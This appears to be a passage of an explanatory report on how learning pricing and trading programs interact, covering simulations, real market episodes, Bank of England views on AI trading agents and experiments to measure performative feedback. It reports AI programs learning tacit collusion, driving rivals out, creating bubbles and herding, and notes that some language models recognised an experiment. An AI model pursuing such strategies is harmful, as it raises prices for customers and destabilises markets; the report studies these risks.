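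The high Claude prices are harder to classify. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing whoever undercuts them, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller by a cent or more, Claude lowered its price in the next round only 18% of the time, and Gemini 22%. This suggests that prices stayed high more because sellers had stopped experimenting than because they feared retaliation. Many of those undercuts may have been tiny, though, and a cut to 1.60 might have drawn a stronger response. The sellers discussed earlier who left rivals out of their demand models could also get stuck at high prices without any threat of retaliation.

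Prices alone are not enough to determine which case applies. The calculation above requires the demand formula and the sellers' costs, which Lee had because the market was simulated.

### Learning to drive a rival out

Learning programs can also reach an equilibrium in which some firms do not survive. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, simulate three firms that sell the same good for four rounds. A firm with demand D sells D − p units at price p. Customers move gradually, so if a firm charges less than the average price, its demand in the next round rises by the difference. A firm must leave if its demand falls below its unit cost, because it can no longer sell anything at a profit.

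Suppose three firms each start with demand of 1, and their unit costs are 0.51, 0.80 and 0.80. The first firm charges 0.52, just above its cost, while the others charge 0.85. The average price is 0.74, so each rival's demand falls by 0.11 a round, from 1 to 0.89 and then to 0.78, and both must leave. The first firm gives up nearly all its profit for those two rounds, though it could have earned about 0.06 in the first round alone. It can then earn about 0.43 a round under the study's rule for dividing up departed firms' customers.

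Real rivals would not keep charging 0.85 while this happened, so Pieroth and colleagues had the three firms learn by playing against one another, using two standard reinforcement learning methods. They then searched for a better strategy for each firm while holding the others' learned strategies fixed. No firm could have gained more than 0.032 by switching, so the outcomes were close to Nash equilibria.

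Which firms survived depended on the first firm's cost. With a very large cost advantage, it drove out both rivals. With a smaller advantage, as at a cost of 0.51, it drove out one rival and shared the market with the other. All three firms survived when their costs were similar, and the other two drove out the first firm when its cost was high enough. These outcomes were the same whether or not firms could see each other's demand.

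Total welfare, counting both customers and firms, sometimes rose when a firm was driven out. Customers benefited from the low prices beforehand, and the firms that left were usually the least efficient. The four-round limit probably favors this result, because the survivors had only a round or two to charge high prices.

In this study, "convergence" refers to the firms' strategies, not their prices. The low-cost firm learned to start with a low price and raise it after a rival left, so prices would still fall and then rise in a market in perfect equilibrium. The firms also trained on 20 million simulated markets in each run, while a real firm learning from its own sales would have only one.

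### Speculators who hold back

Speculators in a financial market collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators discover that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, in a market where each share bought raises the price by $1. If each buys the amount that is best for itself, given what the other buys, they buy 3.33 shares each and the price rises to $106.67. Each earns $11.11. If they agreed to buy only 2.5 shares each, the price would stop at $105 and each would earn $12.50. The price would also end further from the share's value, so other investors would learn less from it.

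In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji let Q-learning programs play the speculators. When random trading by others was light or heavy, but not in between, the programs earned more than competing speculators would. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) explains that the causes differed at the two extremes. With little random trading, the programs learned that an aggressive order could push the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively too, so they traded less aggressively to avoid this punishment.

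With a lot of random trading, the programs avoided aggressive orders because of bad luck. If an aggressive order happened to lose money, its entry in the table fell, and the program might stop placing such orders and so collect no more data that could have corrected the entry. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first case. Profits look similar in both cases, so an observer who saw only profits could not tell whether the programs had learned a threat or failed to learn.

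Noise had the opposite effect in Hansen and colleagues' study, where it led the price-setting algorithms to charge competitive prices. Whether noise protects a market from collusion therefore depends on how the programs learn.

### Speculators who create a trend

The programs in that study only reacted to past results. Newer ones also plan by predicting how their trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes how these programs behave when the market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

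In the same tiny market, suppose a share is worth $100 and speculators gradually buy four, paying $102 on average as the price climbs to $104. If nobody else trades, selling the four shares takes the price back down, and they receive $102 on average, so they gain nothing. But if positive-feedback investors buy one share for every $2 the price has risen, the $4 rise leads them to buy two, and the price reaches $106. The speculators now sell their four shares at an average of $104 and make $8.

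Speculators would find this hard to coordinate. If two of them hold two shares each, the first to sell gets $105 a share on average and the second gets $103, so each wants to sell first. Dou explains that if one sells before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish it. In the simulations, planning programs overcame both problems without communicating. When positive-feedback trading was strong, they converged on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from them. Prices kept fluctuating after the strategies had settled, as in the predation study.

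Goldstein argues that such experiments are credible evidence about real markets because the programs, unlike people, cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. This may be true of Q-learners, though some of the language models in the forecasting experiments could identify the experiment. A more serious doubt, which the argument does not address, is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. The researchers chose how strongly the positive-feedback investors respond, and the bubbles depend on that choice. Simulated speculators also tend to have more information than real ones. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a 2026 study of language-model traders, the prompt gives each trader the asset's exact value every period and states that one other trader has it too.

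### Traders trained apart and traders together

A trader's behavior when it trains alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves among other traders. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of reinforcement learning trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. An "arbitrageur" earned rewards for steady returns, a "manipulator" for trading often, and a "herd-follower" for following recent price trends. Herd-followers had the most spells of heavy losses, but these were short. Manipulators had the fewest but longest spells, and arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to risk.

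These are pilot results from one training run for each setup. On two of the currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned not to trade at all, a very stable strategy that isn't useful. The traders learned separately, from recorded prices that their trades could not move, so the study contains no feedback between them.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, works out in theory what would happen if they traded together. In the model, a fixed formula sets prices, and herd-followers always trade in the direction of the last price change. As in the tiny market above, a trader's own effect on the price cancels out when it buys and then sells, so it can profit only from what others do. Betting against the herd loses money on average, because the herd makes the last move more likely to continue. Joining the herd can be profitable, and more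 so as others join.

In one simulation of this model, the share of profit-seeking traders who traded with the herd fell from 15% to about 1%, but when it started at 40%, it rose to 98%. Price falls then lasted 3.6 periods on average, compared with 2.6 when only the herd-followers traded. The steady arbitrageur of the first study might therefore make a market less stable if there were a herd for it to follow. This conclusion assumes that the asset has no outside price, since a trader who could sell it elsewhere for what it was worth would have a reason to bet against the herd.

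Dealers who earn a fee for taking the other side of trades can restore some stability, but they may leave suddenly. In Aldridge's example, they all stop trading when the capital following the herd rises above 0.51 (in the model's units) and return only when it falls below 0.21.

Aldridge proves that a market dominated by herd-followers has exactly the same volatility as one dominated by equally influential traders who bet against the last move, so volatility can't be used to tell which kind of feedback a market has. But if the dominant traders in each market move the price as much as typical news does, price falls last 6.3 periods on average in the herd-following market and 1.2 in the other.

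### Automated accounts that sell together

Traders can also move a price together without reacting to one another's strategies, because their software responds to the same signal. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates automated investment accounts that rely on a few AI models for their views of 20 large American stocks. The stocks' underlying returns come from real data for 1990–2022, and the accounts' trades move prices further. The accounts follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views to match similarities measured between real language models.

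The views are very similar. The average correlation between two clients' views in the model is

(1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from a client's own circumstances, ρ is the share of the remainder that is common to all AI models, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli takes h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which gives a correlation of 0.49. The value of H comes from a month in which one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. However many clients there are, their average view varies as much as the average view of about two independent investors, since 1/0.49 is 2.0. If every client had a different provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because different models still share much of their view.

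Kohli measured the market-wide selling caused by such similar accounts as the size of the worst 1% of five-day falls, counting only the part that the accounts' own trades caused. It grew with the accounts' share of the market, from 0.62% at a share of 1% to 2.16% at a share of 15%, but did not grow with the concentration of providers. When an account's assessment of a stock worsens, it usually sells that stock to buy another, so similar assessments push individual stocks up or down without moving the whole market much.

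The market-wide selling came mostly from the accounts' safety rules. Half of the accounts reduce their stocks when volatility rises above a target. For example, a client with a volatility target of 12% might normally keep 60% of its money in stocks. If measured volatility rises to 16%, the rule cuts that share by a quarter, to 45%. Every account estimates volatility from the same prices in the same way, so the accounts with this rule all sell at about the same time, which pushes prices down and can raise volatility again. Other accounts halve their stocks after losing 15%. This is close to the portfolio insurance of 1987, but with millions of small clients instead of a few large funds.

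Kohli compared several remedies by rerunning identical markets with one change at a time, with the accounts holding 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personalized views | +6% (±3) |
| Large random changes to each account's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping the accounts' trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
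| Giving accounts different targets and thresholds | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The first three remedies, which make the accounts' views less alike, did not reduce market-wide selling. The others, which make the timing or size of their trades less alike, all did. The best remedy depends on the rule the accounts follow. When every account had a volatility target, varying the settings cut selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19% because every account still saw the same rise in volatility. When every account sold after losses, slower trading cut selling by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

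When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with automated accounts holding 10% of the market, the accounts deepened a fall of about 40% by another 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the accounts sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market fell slightly less. The model leaves out investors who would buy when automated accounts sell too cheaply and those who would sell ahead of them, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

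### When every model reads the same false report

Shared views matter more when they concern the whole market. Kohli also gave the accounts falsely pessimistic news for five days. When the news reached only one provider, prices fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the accounts, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When it reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2% whether there were ten equal providers or one dominant one. Having many providers therefore protects a market from a fault in one model, but not from a false report that reaches all of them. Slower trading, varied settings and a cap on trading together roughly halved the fall caused by the report, to 0.64%.

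*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested a similar situation with real language models as traders. All three models always traded in the direction that moved the price toward the asset's true value when the commentary they read was neutral, but they traded in the opposite direction when shared commentary discredited the information about that value. In that case, the market did worse than one with only random traders.

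Adding more traders does not help here, because they all make the same mistake, as the merger traders did when their databases shared a gap. Their trades might look like a coordinated attack in price data, but the traders are not colluding, and each loses money when the price returns to the asset's true value.

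## What has been observed in markets with many algorithms

In a real market, researchers can usually see prices and trades but not the software behind them. They may recognize a pattern from theory, such as a cycle or a runaway, without knowing whether retraining produced it. A program with a fixed rule, such as always charging 1% less than a rival, also reacts to other programs, but it has no model to refit to new market data. The retraining feedback in the mathematical theory requires programs that learn from data their rivals helped create.

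### Higher margins at German gas stations

German gas stations change their prices several times a day and must report every change to a government office. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as the supplier of a widely adopted program.

No public list showed which stations used such software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. A new manager might change one of these, so they looked for stations where several changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations met that test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

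A station might also adopt software because competition on its street is changing, and that change could affect its margin (the retail price minus the wholesale price) even without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station. A national decision is unlikely to depend on one street, though a brand that buys new software may change other things at the same time.

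Margins rose after fuel stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Better demand forecasting alone should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did, according to the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. A 28% rise would take a margin of 8 cents a liter to about 10 cents.

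Fast reactions alone could explain why both stations had to adopt the software. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 10 cents, and a station that cuts its price by 1 cent sells 300 liters more per hour until its rival matches the cut. In a ten-hour day, a station earns €1,000 if neither cuts. A station that cuts at the start of the day earns €1,035 if its rival takes five hours to match, but €927 if the rival's software matches after one hour. Cutting is therefore unprofitable for both stations only when both have the software, because a station whose rival lacks it can still gain by cutting.

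The timing suggests that learning played a part. In the early versions of the study, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other, as Q-learning programs did in simulated markets. A fixed matching rule should have raised margins sooner. But managers may have needed a year to trust the software, or the supplier may have changed its settings. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that a common supplier can enable its clients to collude even if their programs do not learn to do so independently.

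Retraining feedback is a plausible but unproven cause of the higher margins. If the programs refitted their models to recent sales and rivals' prices, two adopters in the same town were learning from data they had produced together. But the price records do not show when any model was refitted, or on what data. They do show that stations kept changing their prices throughout the day, even though average margins were higher.

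### Undercutting and resetting online

Sellers on Amazon's marketplace often use repricing tools, which change a price automatically when a competitor's price changes. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers cut their prices by about 17% when they started using such tools, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Some of the drop might have happened without the tools, because a seller who plans to cut prices has a reason to buy one.

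Companies that sell these tools responded to the price wars with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers of the same item take turns undercutting each other by $1, and neither will go below $10. Both soon charge $10. If the first seller's program instead returns to $20 whenever undercutting would take its price below $12, the second seller then charges $19, the first $18, and so on down to $11, when the first returns to $20. If the changes are evenly spaced, the lowest price on offer averages $14.60 over the cycle.

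Musolff found that resets led competitors to raise their prices. The evidence is better than for the initial price cuts, because the timing of some resets varied almost at random, so they were unlikely to coincide with other changes in the market. Musolff also modeled what would happen as more sellers chose resetting strategies. The model predicts that prices first fall and then rise sharply, and that with some pairs of strategies the average price reaches the monopoly level. Musolff did not observe this long-run rise.

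These cycles do not need retraining. The repricing programs follow fixed rules, and a person has to replace a rule when it stops being profitable. The toolmakers learned from the price wars and redesigned their products. This created feedback between sellers' strategies, but it worked through product development and took much longer than a price cycle.

Unequal repricing speeds can raise prices without producing a price cycle. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses hourly prices for allergy medicines collected from five large online retailers. Two could change prices at any hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The faster retailers responded to the slower ones' price changes and generally charged less. The weekly retailers charged roughly 30% more than the fastest one for the same products.

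The two sellers from the earlier section on missing rivals show how this can happen. Each has sales of 120 minus 10 times its own price plus 5 times its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 8 and earn 640. Suppose instead that the second seller can always reprice after seeing the first seller's price, p1. Its most profitable reply is 6 + 0.25p1. The first seller knows that a higher price will lead its rival to raise its price too, so it charges 8.57. The second seller replies with 8.14. The first earns 643 and the second earns 663.

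Both sellers gain, and the faster one gains more while charging less. Neither has to punish the other or learn anything once the rules are in place. When Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the medicine market, average prices were about 5% higher than if all the retailers had set prices simultaneously. The retailers also differed in their customers and reputations, so the 30% gap is not an estimate of the effect of speed. Brown and MacKay saw the retailers' prices but not their software, so some of the programs could have been retrained, though their explanation does not require it.

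### A book priced at $23.7 million

In April 2011, a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, and found two new copies on Amazon for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Used copies cost about $35. Eisen recorded the prices over the following days and explained them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

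Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price charged by another seller, bordeebook. Later the same day, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Between April 8 and April 18, bordeebook's price rose from $2,198,177.95 to a peak of $23,698,655.93, about what ten rounds at this rate would produce. Starting from $100, the price would have taken about 52 days to reach that peak. On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed.

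If either seller's price had stayed fixed, the other seller would have changed its price once and then stopped. Prices kept climbing because the product of the two sellers' ratios was greater than 1. With profnath charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have made prices climb, and any smaller markup would have made them drift slowly toward zero. Prices would still have grown by about 9% a day if each seller had moved only halfway to its target every day. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase.

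Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below its competitor's. The other seller may not have had a copy. It could have relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, then bought profnath's copy to fill the order, which would explain the markup of 27%.

Both ratios stayed the same, so no model was retrained here. Retraining on sales might have prevented the runaway increase, because presumably nobody was buying the book at these prices. The case shows that two programs can push a price to absurd levels even with fixed ratios, but the book was rare and had only two sellers of new copies. In a market with many sellers, customers could have bought from someone else, as they could here if they accepted a used copy.

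### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Programs can also move prices together because they hold similar positions. In the week of August 6, 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suffered unusually large losses. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30% in a week, and the bank and other investors put in $3 billion to support it.

Quantitative hedge funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that resembled theirs. Each day, it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold borrowed shares that had done better. The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, August 7, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday.

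Borrowing turned these movements into serious losses. Khandani and Lo estimated that the strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more funds were pursuing similar trades. Funds that wanted to keep their returns up had to borrow more. A fund that borrowed enough to multiply the simulated returns by four would have lost about 25% by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, Friday's rebound would have reduced its loss for the week to about 7%. If it had sold half of them on Thursday evening to satisfy its lenders, it would have ended the week down about 16%.

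Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their shares quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgage securities. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, some of which then had to sell too. The same process occurred at Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The rise in the broad American stock market on Tuesday and Wednesday, while the strategy was losing money, supports their explanation. So does the rebound on Friday, which suggests that forced trades had moved prices, rather than news about the companies.

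Nobody has established who sold first, or why. Using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) later found signs that funds had been selling these positions since July. They also found that a simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, and concluded that some market makers had temporarily withdrawn on August 8, which would have made each sale move prices further. Both the selling and the withdrawal could have contributed to the loss, but the data do not show how much of it each one caused.

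Retraining is unlikely to have driven losses that developed over three days. The funds were responding to falling capital and lenders' demands, and they could have sold the same shares without changing any model. Retraining may have mattered more in the preceding years. If many funds repeatedly fitted models to the same price history, they would have tended to find the same trades, and their trading would have changed the price history they fitted next. The shrinking returns fit that account, but cheaper trading and open imitation could also have caused them.

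### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours, according to a joint report by the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010).

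The program sold so fast because it set its selling rate according to trading volume. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next minute, or 9,000 if volume doubled. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to avoid holding many contracts. They bought some of the contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

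The E-mini's price fell by about 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was by then down nearly 1,000 points for the day, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. Most prices had recovered within about half an hour.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records showing which account made each E-mini trade, data that most researchers lack. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and did not change how they traded when it began. These traders usually absorbed little of a large sale and traded in the direction of very recent price movements, so they did not stop the fall.

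The causes are still in dispute. The exchange's operator pointed out that the mutual fund company's sales were less than 9% of volume while its program was running, and argued that the company's orders were legitimate. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But he had switched off his spoofing program at about the time the steepest fall began, and his plea does not establish how far his orders moved the price.

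Whatever first caused it, the crash involved programs that followed fixed rules. The selling program had no forecasting model to retrain, and the fall ended before any firm could have collected the data, trained a new model and deployed it. The feedback occurred through trading volume, prices and traders' holdings. A model later trained on that day's data would have learned from the effects of other programs, but it could only have influenced later markets.

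### Learning agents in 2025 and 2026

No well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows learning programs or language-model agents destabilizing a real market by reacting to one another. The clearest recent examples of trading that amplified price movements do not depend on such agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on November 26, reports that shares in AI companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections, and that some hedge funds amplified the fall by reducing their borrowing. The Bank does not attribute the selling to AI traders.

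The Bank also reports that leveraged exchange-traded funds can deepen falls in share prices, citing recent volatility in South Korea. Such a fund promises investors a multiple of an index's daily return. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money and promises twice the return, so it holds $200 million of shares. If the index falls by 10%, the fund loses $20 million. It then has $80 million of investors' money and $180 million of shares, and must sell $20 million of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio. All funds of this kind have to sell after the same fall and buy after a rise. Their trades also follow a fixed rule, in this case a simple formula.

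Officials are mostly concerned about what AI agents might do. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public list of AI incidents and hazards, describes harm that could plausibly occur rather than harm that has occurred.

The Bank has not reported such a case, but it has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026 the Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that would threaten the whole system, but judged that the risk would probably grow, perhaps quickly.

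In *Agents of change* (June 30, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, cited a review by market practitioners to argue that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Hall returned to the subject of trading agents on November 11 in a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Committee met eight days after the speech and again described the use of AI agents in systemically important functions as limited.

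| Subject | What the Bank reports having observed | What it expects or considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agents | Firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks | Agents that respond alike could amplify volatility in a crisis |
| Agents at different firms | Limited use in systemically important functions | Actions that each firm intended could combine to destabilize markets |
| Consumers' agents | Launches in other countries, and some banks restricting access to accounts | Similar responses could speed up withdrawals and shifts between investments |
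| Borrowing by investors | Hedge funds and leveraged funds amplified some price falls in 2026 | In a worse shock, losses on shares could lead to sales of government bonds |

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, surveyed firms about their use of AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results, published in October. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions. In response to another question, 22% reported having agents with conditional autonomy and 2% reported having agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, not money, and treat an agent that answers customers' emails the same as one that trades bonds, so they are weak evidence of how strongly agents could move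 prices.

The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, on a project called Logos. The project simulates markets in which AI agents manage portfolios, to examine which features of the agents lead them to herd. Breeden also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. The five-second pause in 2010 stopped trading in one contract, and it worked even though nobody yet knew why the price was falling.

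The Financial Policy Committee wants records that identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Such records would have helped in August 2007, when nobody could tell who was selling. To identify retraining feedback, investigators would also need to know when each firm deployed a new model and which data it had trained on. The German gasoline records lack this information.

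## Experiments a firm can run to measure the feedback

If a ride-hailing company deploys a new model in the month a stadium opens, and demand rises, the company can't tell from its records how much of the rise the model caused. The same problem exists in ordinary months, because a forecast normally depends only on its input data. Suppose the company always forecasts 5 more ride requests on concert nights, and actual requests on those nights are 4 higher. The concert may add 4 while the forecast has no effect, or the concert may add 7 while the higher fares that result from the forecast remove 3. Data from more concerts wouldn't show which explanation is right.

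*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that past data generally cannot separate a prediction's effect on the outcome from the effect of the inputs behind it, even if the firm recorded every prediction. The paper identifies three exceptions. The first is a prediction that takes only a few values. If a surge fare switches on when forecast demand passes a cutoff, nights just below and just above the cutoff are nearly alike but have different fares. The second is a model that depends on its inputs in a much more complicated way than the outcome does. The third is a prediction that is partly random, and a firm can add the randomness on purpose. If a ride-hailing company tosses a coin each Friday to decide whether to raise its forecast, events at a nearby stadium affect both sets of Fridays equally on average.

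### Tossing a coin for each prediction

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this idea into a test for yes-or-no predictions. A firm assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random and compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. It can do this while collecting its first training data, before it deploys any model. If the outcome's frequencies are α0 and α1, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

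N = 3.84 × [2(α0 + α1) − (α0 + α1)²] / [2(α0 − α1)²]

N is 190 for frequencies of 50% and 60%, and about 19,200 for 50% and 51%. With that many cases, the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the firm would need roughly twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset that records this kind of feedback directly, so they used data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion store that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

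The test compares averages, so opposite effects can cancel. If a high forecast brings more drivers to the suburbs and raises fares in the center, demand may rise in the suburbs and fall by the same amount in the center. The company would find no overall effect, even though its forecasts changed demand in both places.

### The checkerboard test

A model can change who appears in the data as well as what happens to them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. A lender using it might divide applicants into income bands, approve everyone in alternate bands and reject everyone else, then swap the approved and rejected bands after every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, a band's share of applications should grow while the lender is approving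 it. A recession might also change the mix of applicants, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse at every swap.

The test measures how each band's share changes between the first 100 and last 100 cases before a swap, then compares the changes that followed correct predictions with those that followed incorrect ones. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran it on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually 50 streams for each setting. When there was no feedback, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, although the significance threshold was 1%. The threshold is therefore not a reliable guide to the chance of a false alarm.

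In their simulations of negative feedback, the detection rate depended heavily on strength:

| Strength of feedback | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% (false alarms) |
| 0.0001 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The strength is how much one prediction changes the weight of similar cases in the simulation. Nobody knows which of these values is closest to the strength in a real market.

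Ordinary drift detectors can show that data have changed, but not why. One that checks for rising errors missed the feedback completely because the feedback made the model more accurate. The checkerboard's detection rate dropped when an ordinary model handled a quarter of the cases, because that model quickly moved the data to a stable state. At this performatively stable point, the data stop drifting even though the model still influences them, so a firm has to run the test before its market settles.

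Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The test worked well on two, but it failed at every strength of feedback on credit card records, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. They have not tried it in a real market, where it would be expensive. A lender would have to reject good applicants and lend to bad ones for as long as the test ran.

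### Measuring the size of the effect

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how far a firm can move the people it deals with. Let z(u) be the data for person u now, and z_f(u) the data that would appear if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

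Here dist is whatever measure of distance suits the data, such as the difference in minutes spent watching videos. The firm doesn't have to try every action, because the effect of any single one is a lower bound on P.

If a firm in the two-firm market could change its forecast by up to 5 units, and each one-unit increase lowered demand by 0.6, its performative power over demand would be 3. It would also be 3 if each one-unit increase raised demand by 0.6, because performative power measures how far demand moves, regardless of direction. A firm that wants to know whether its market will oscillate or run away must therefore also record the direction of the effect.

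Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power, or ability to steer customers, gains little from steering its data and can fit the data it has. In their model, competition reduces each firm's power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. But low power for each firm doesn't make joint retraining safe. If ten firms each move a shared demand figure by −0.12, their combined feedback multiplier is −1.2.

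Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's screen, so they needed no help from Google or Bing. For each Google search, the extension chose at random among the original page and six altered versions. Some versions swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice.

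The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, whom the researchers had contacted personally or by email. It recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable, and almost 99% of those were on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place but 24% when it swapped places with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding the ads and boxes together reduced its clicks by 66%.

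Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt conclude that every ranking they tried was close to performatively stable. If a search engine learned only from clicks on its own ranking, the data would therefore seem to support almost any order it had chosen.

A marketplace for hiring professionals tested its rankings in a similar way. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that the company shuffled its search results over an extended period, with only small average effects on contacts and matches. Position mattered, but much less than the company had estimated from its ordinary records, presumably because the professionals it normally ranked highest would have attracted more customers in any position.

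Both experiments measured how people reacted to a single page of results, but not what happens after a search engine or its competitors retrain on those reactions.

### When both halves of a test share a market

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which gives one version to a random half of customers or products and another version to the rest. This works if the two halves don't affect each other, but in a shared market they often do.

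Suppose a rental platform charges 10 for every listing and divides its listings into two equal groups. Each listing's bookings are 80, minus 10 times its own price, plus 8 times the price in the other group. At a price of 10, every listing gets 60 bookings and earns 600. The platform then raises the price to 11 in one group. Those listings now earn 550, while the others gain some of their customers and earn 680. Comparing the two groups suggests that the increase costs 130 per listing. But if the platform raised every price to 11, each listing would earn 638, which is 38 more than at a price of 10.

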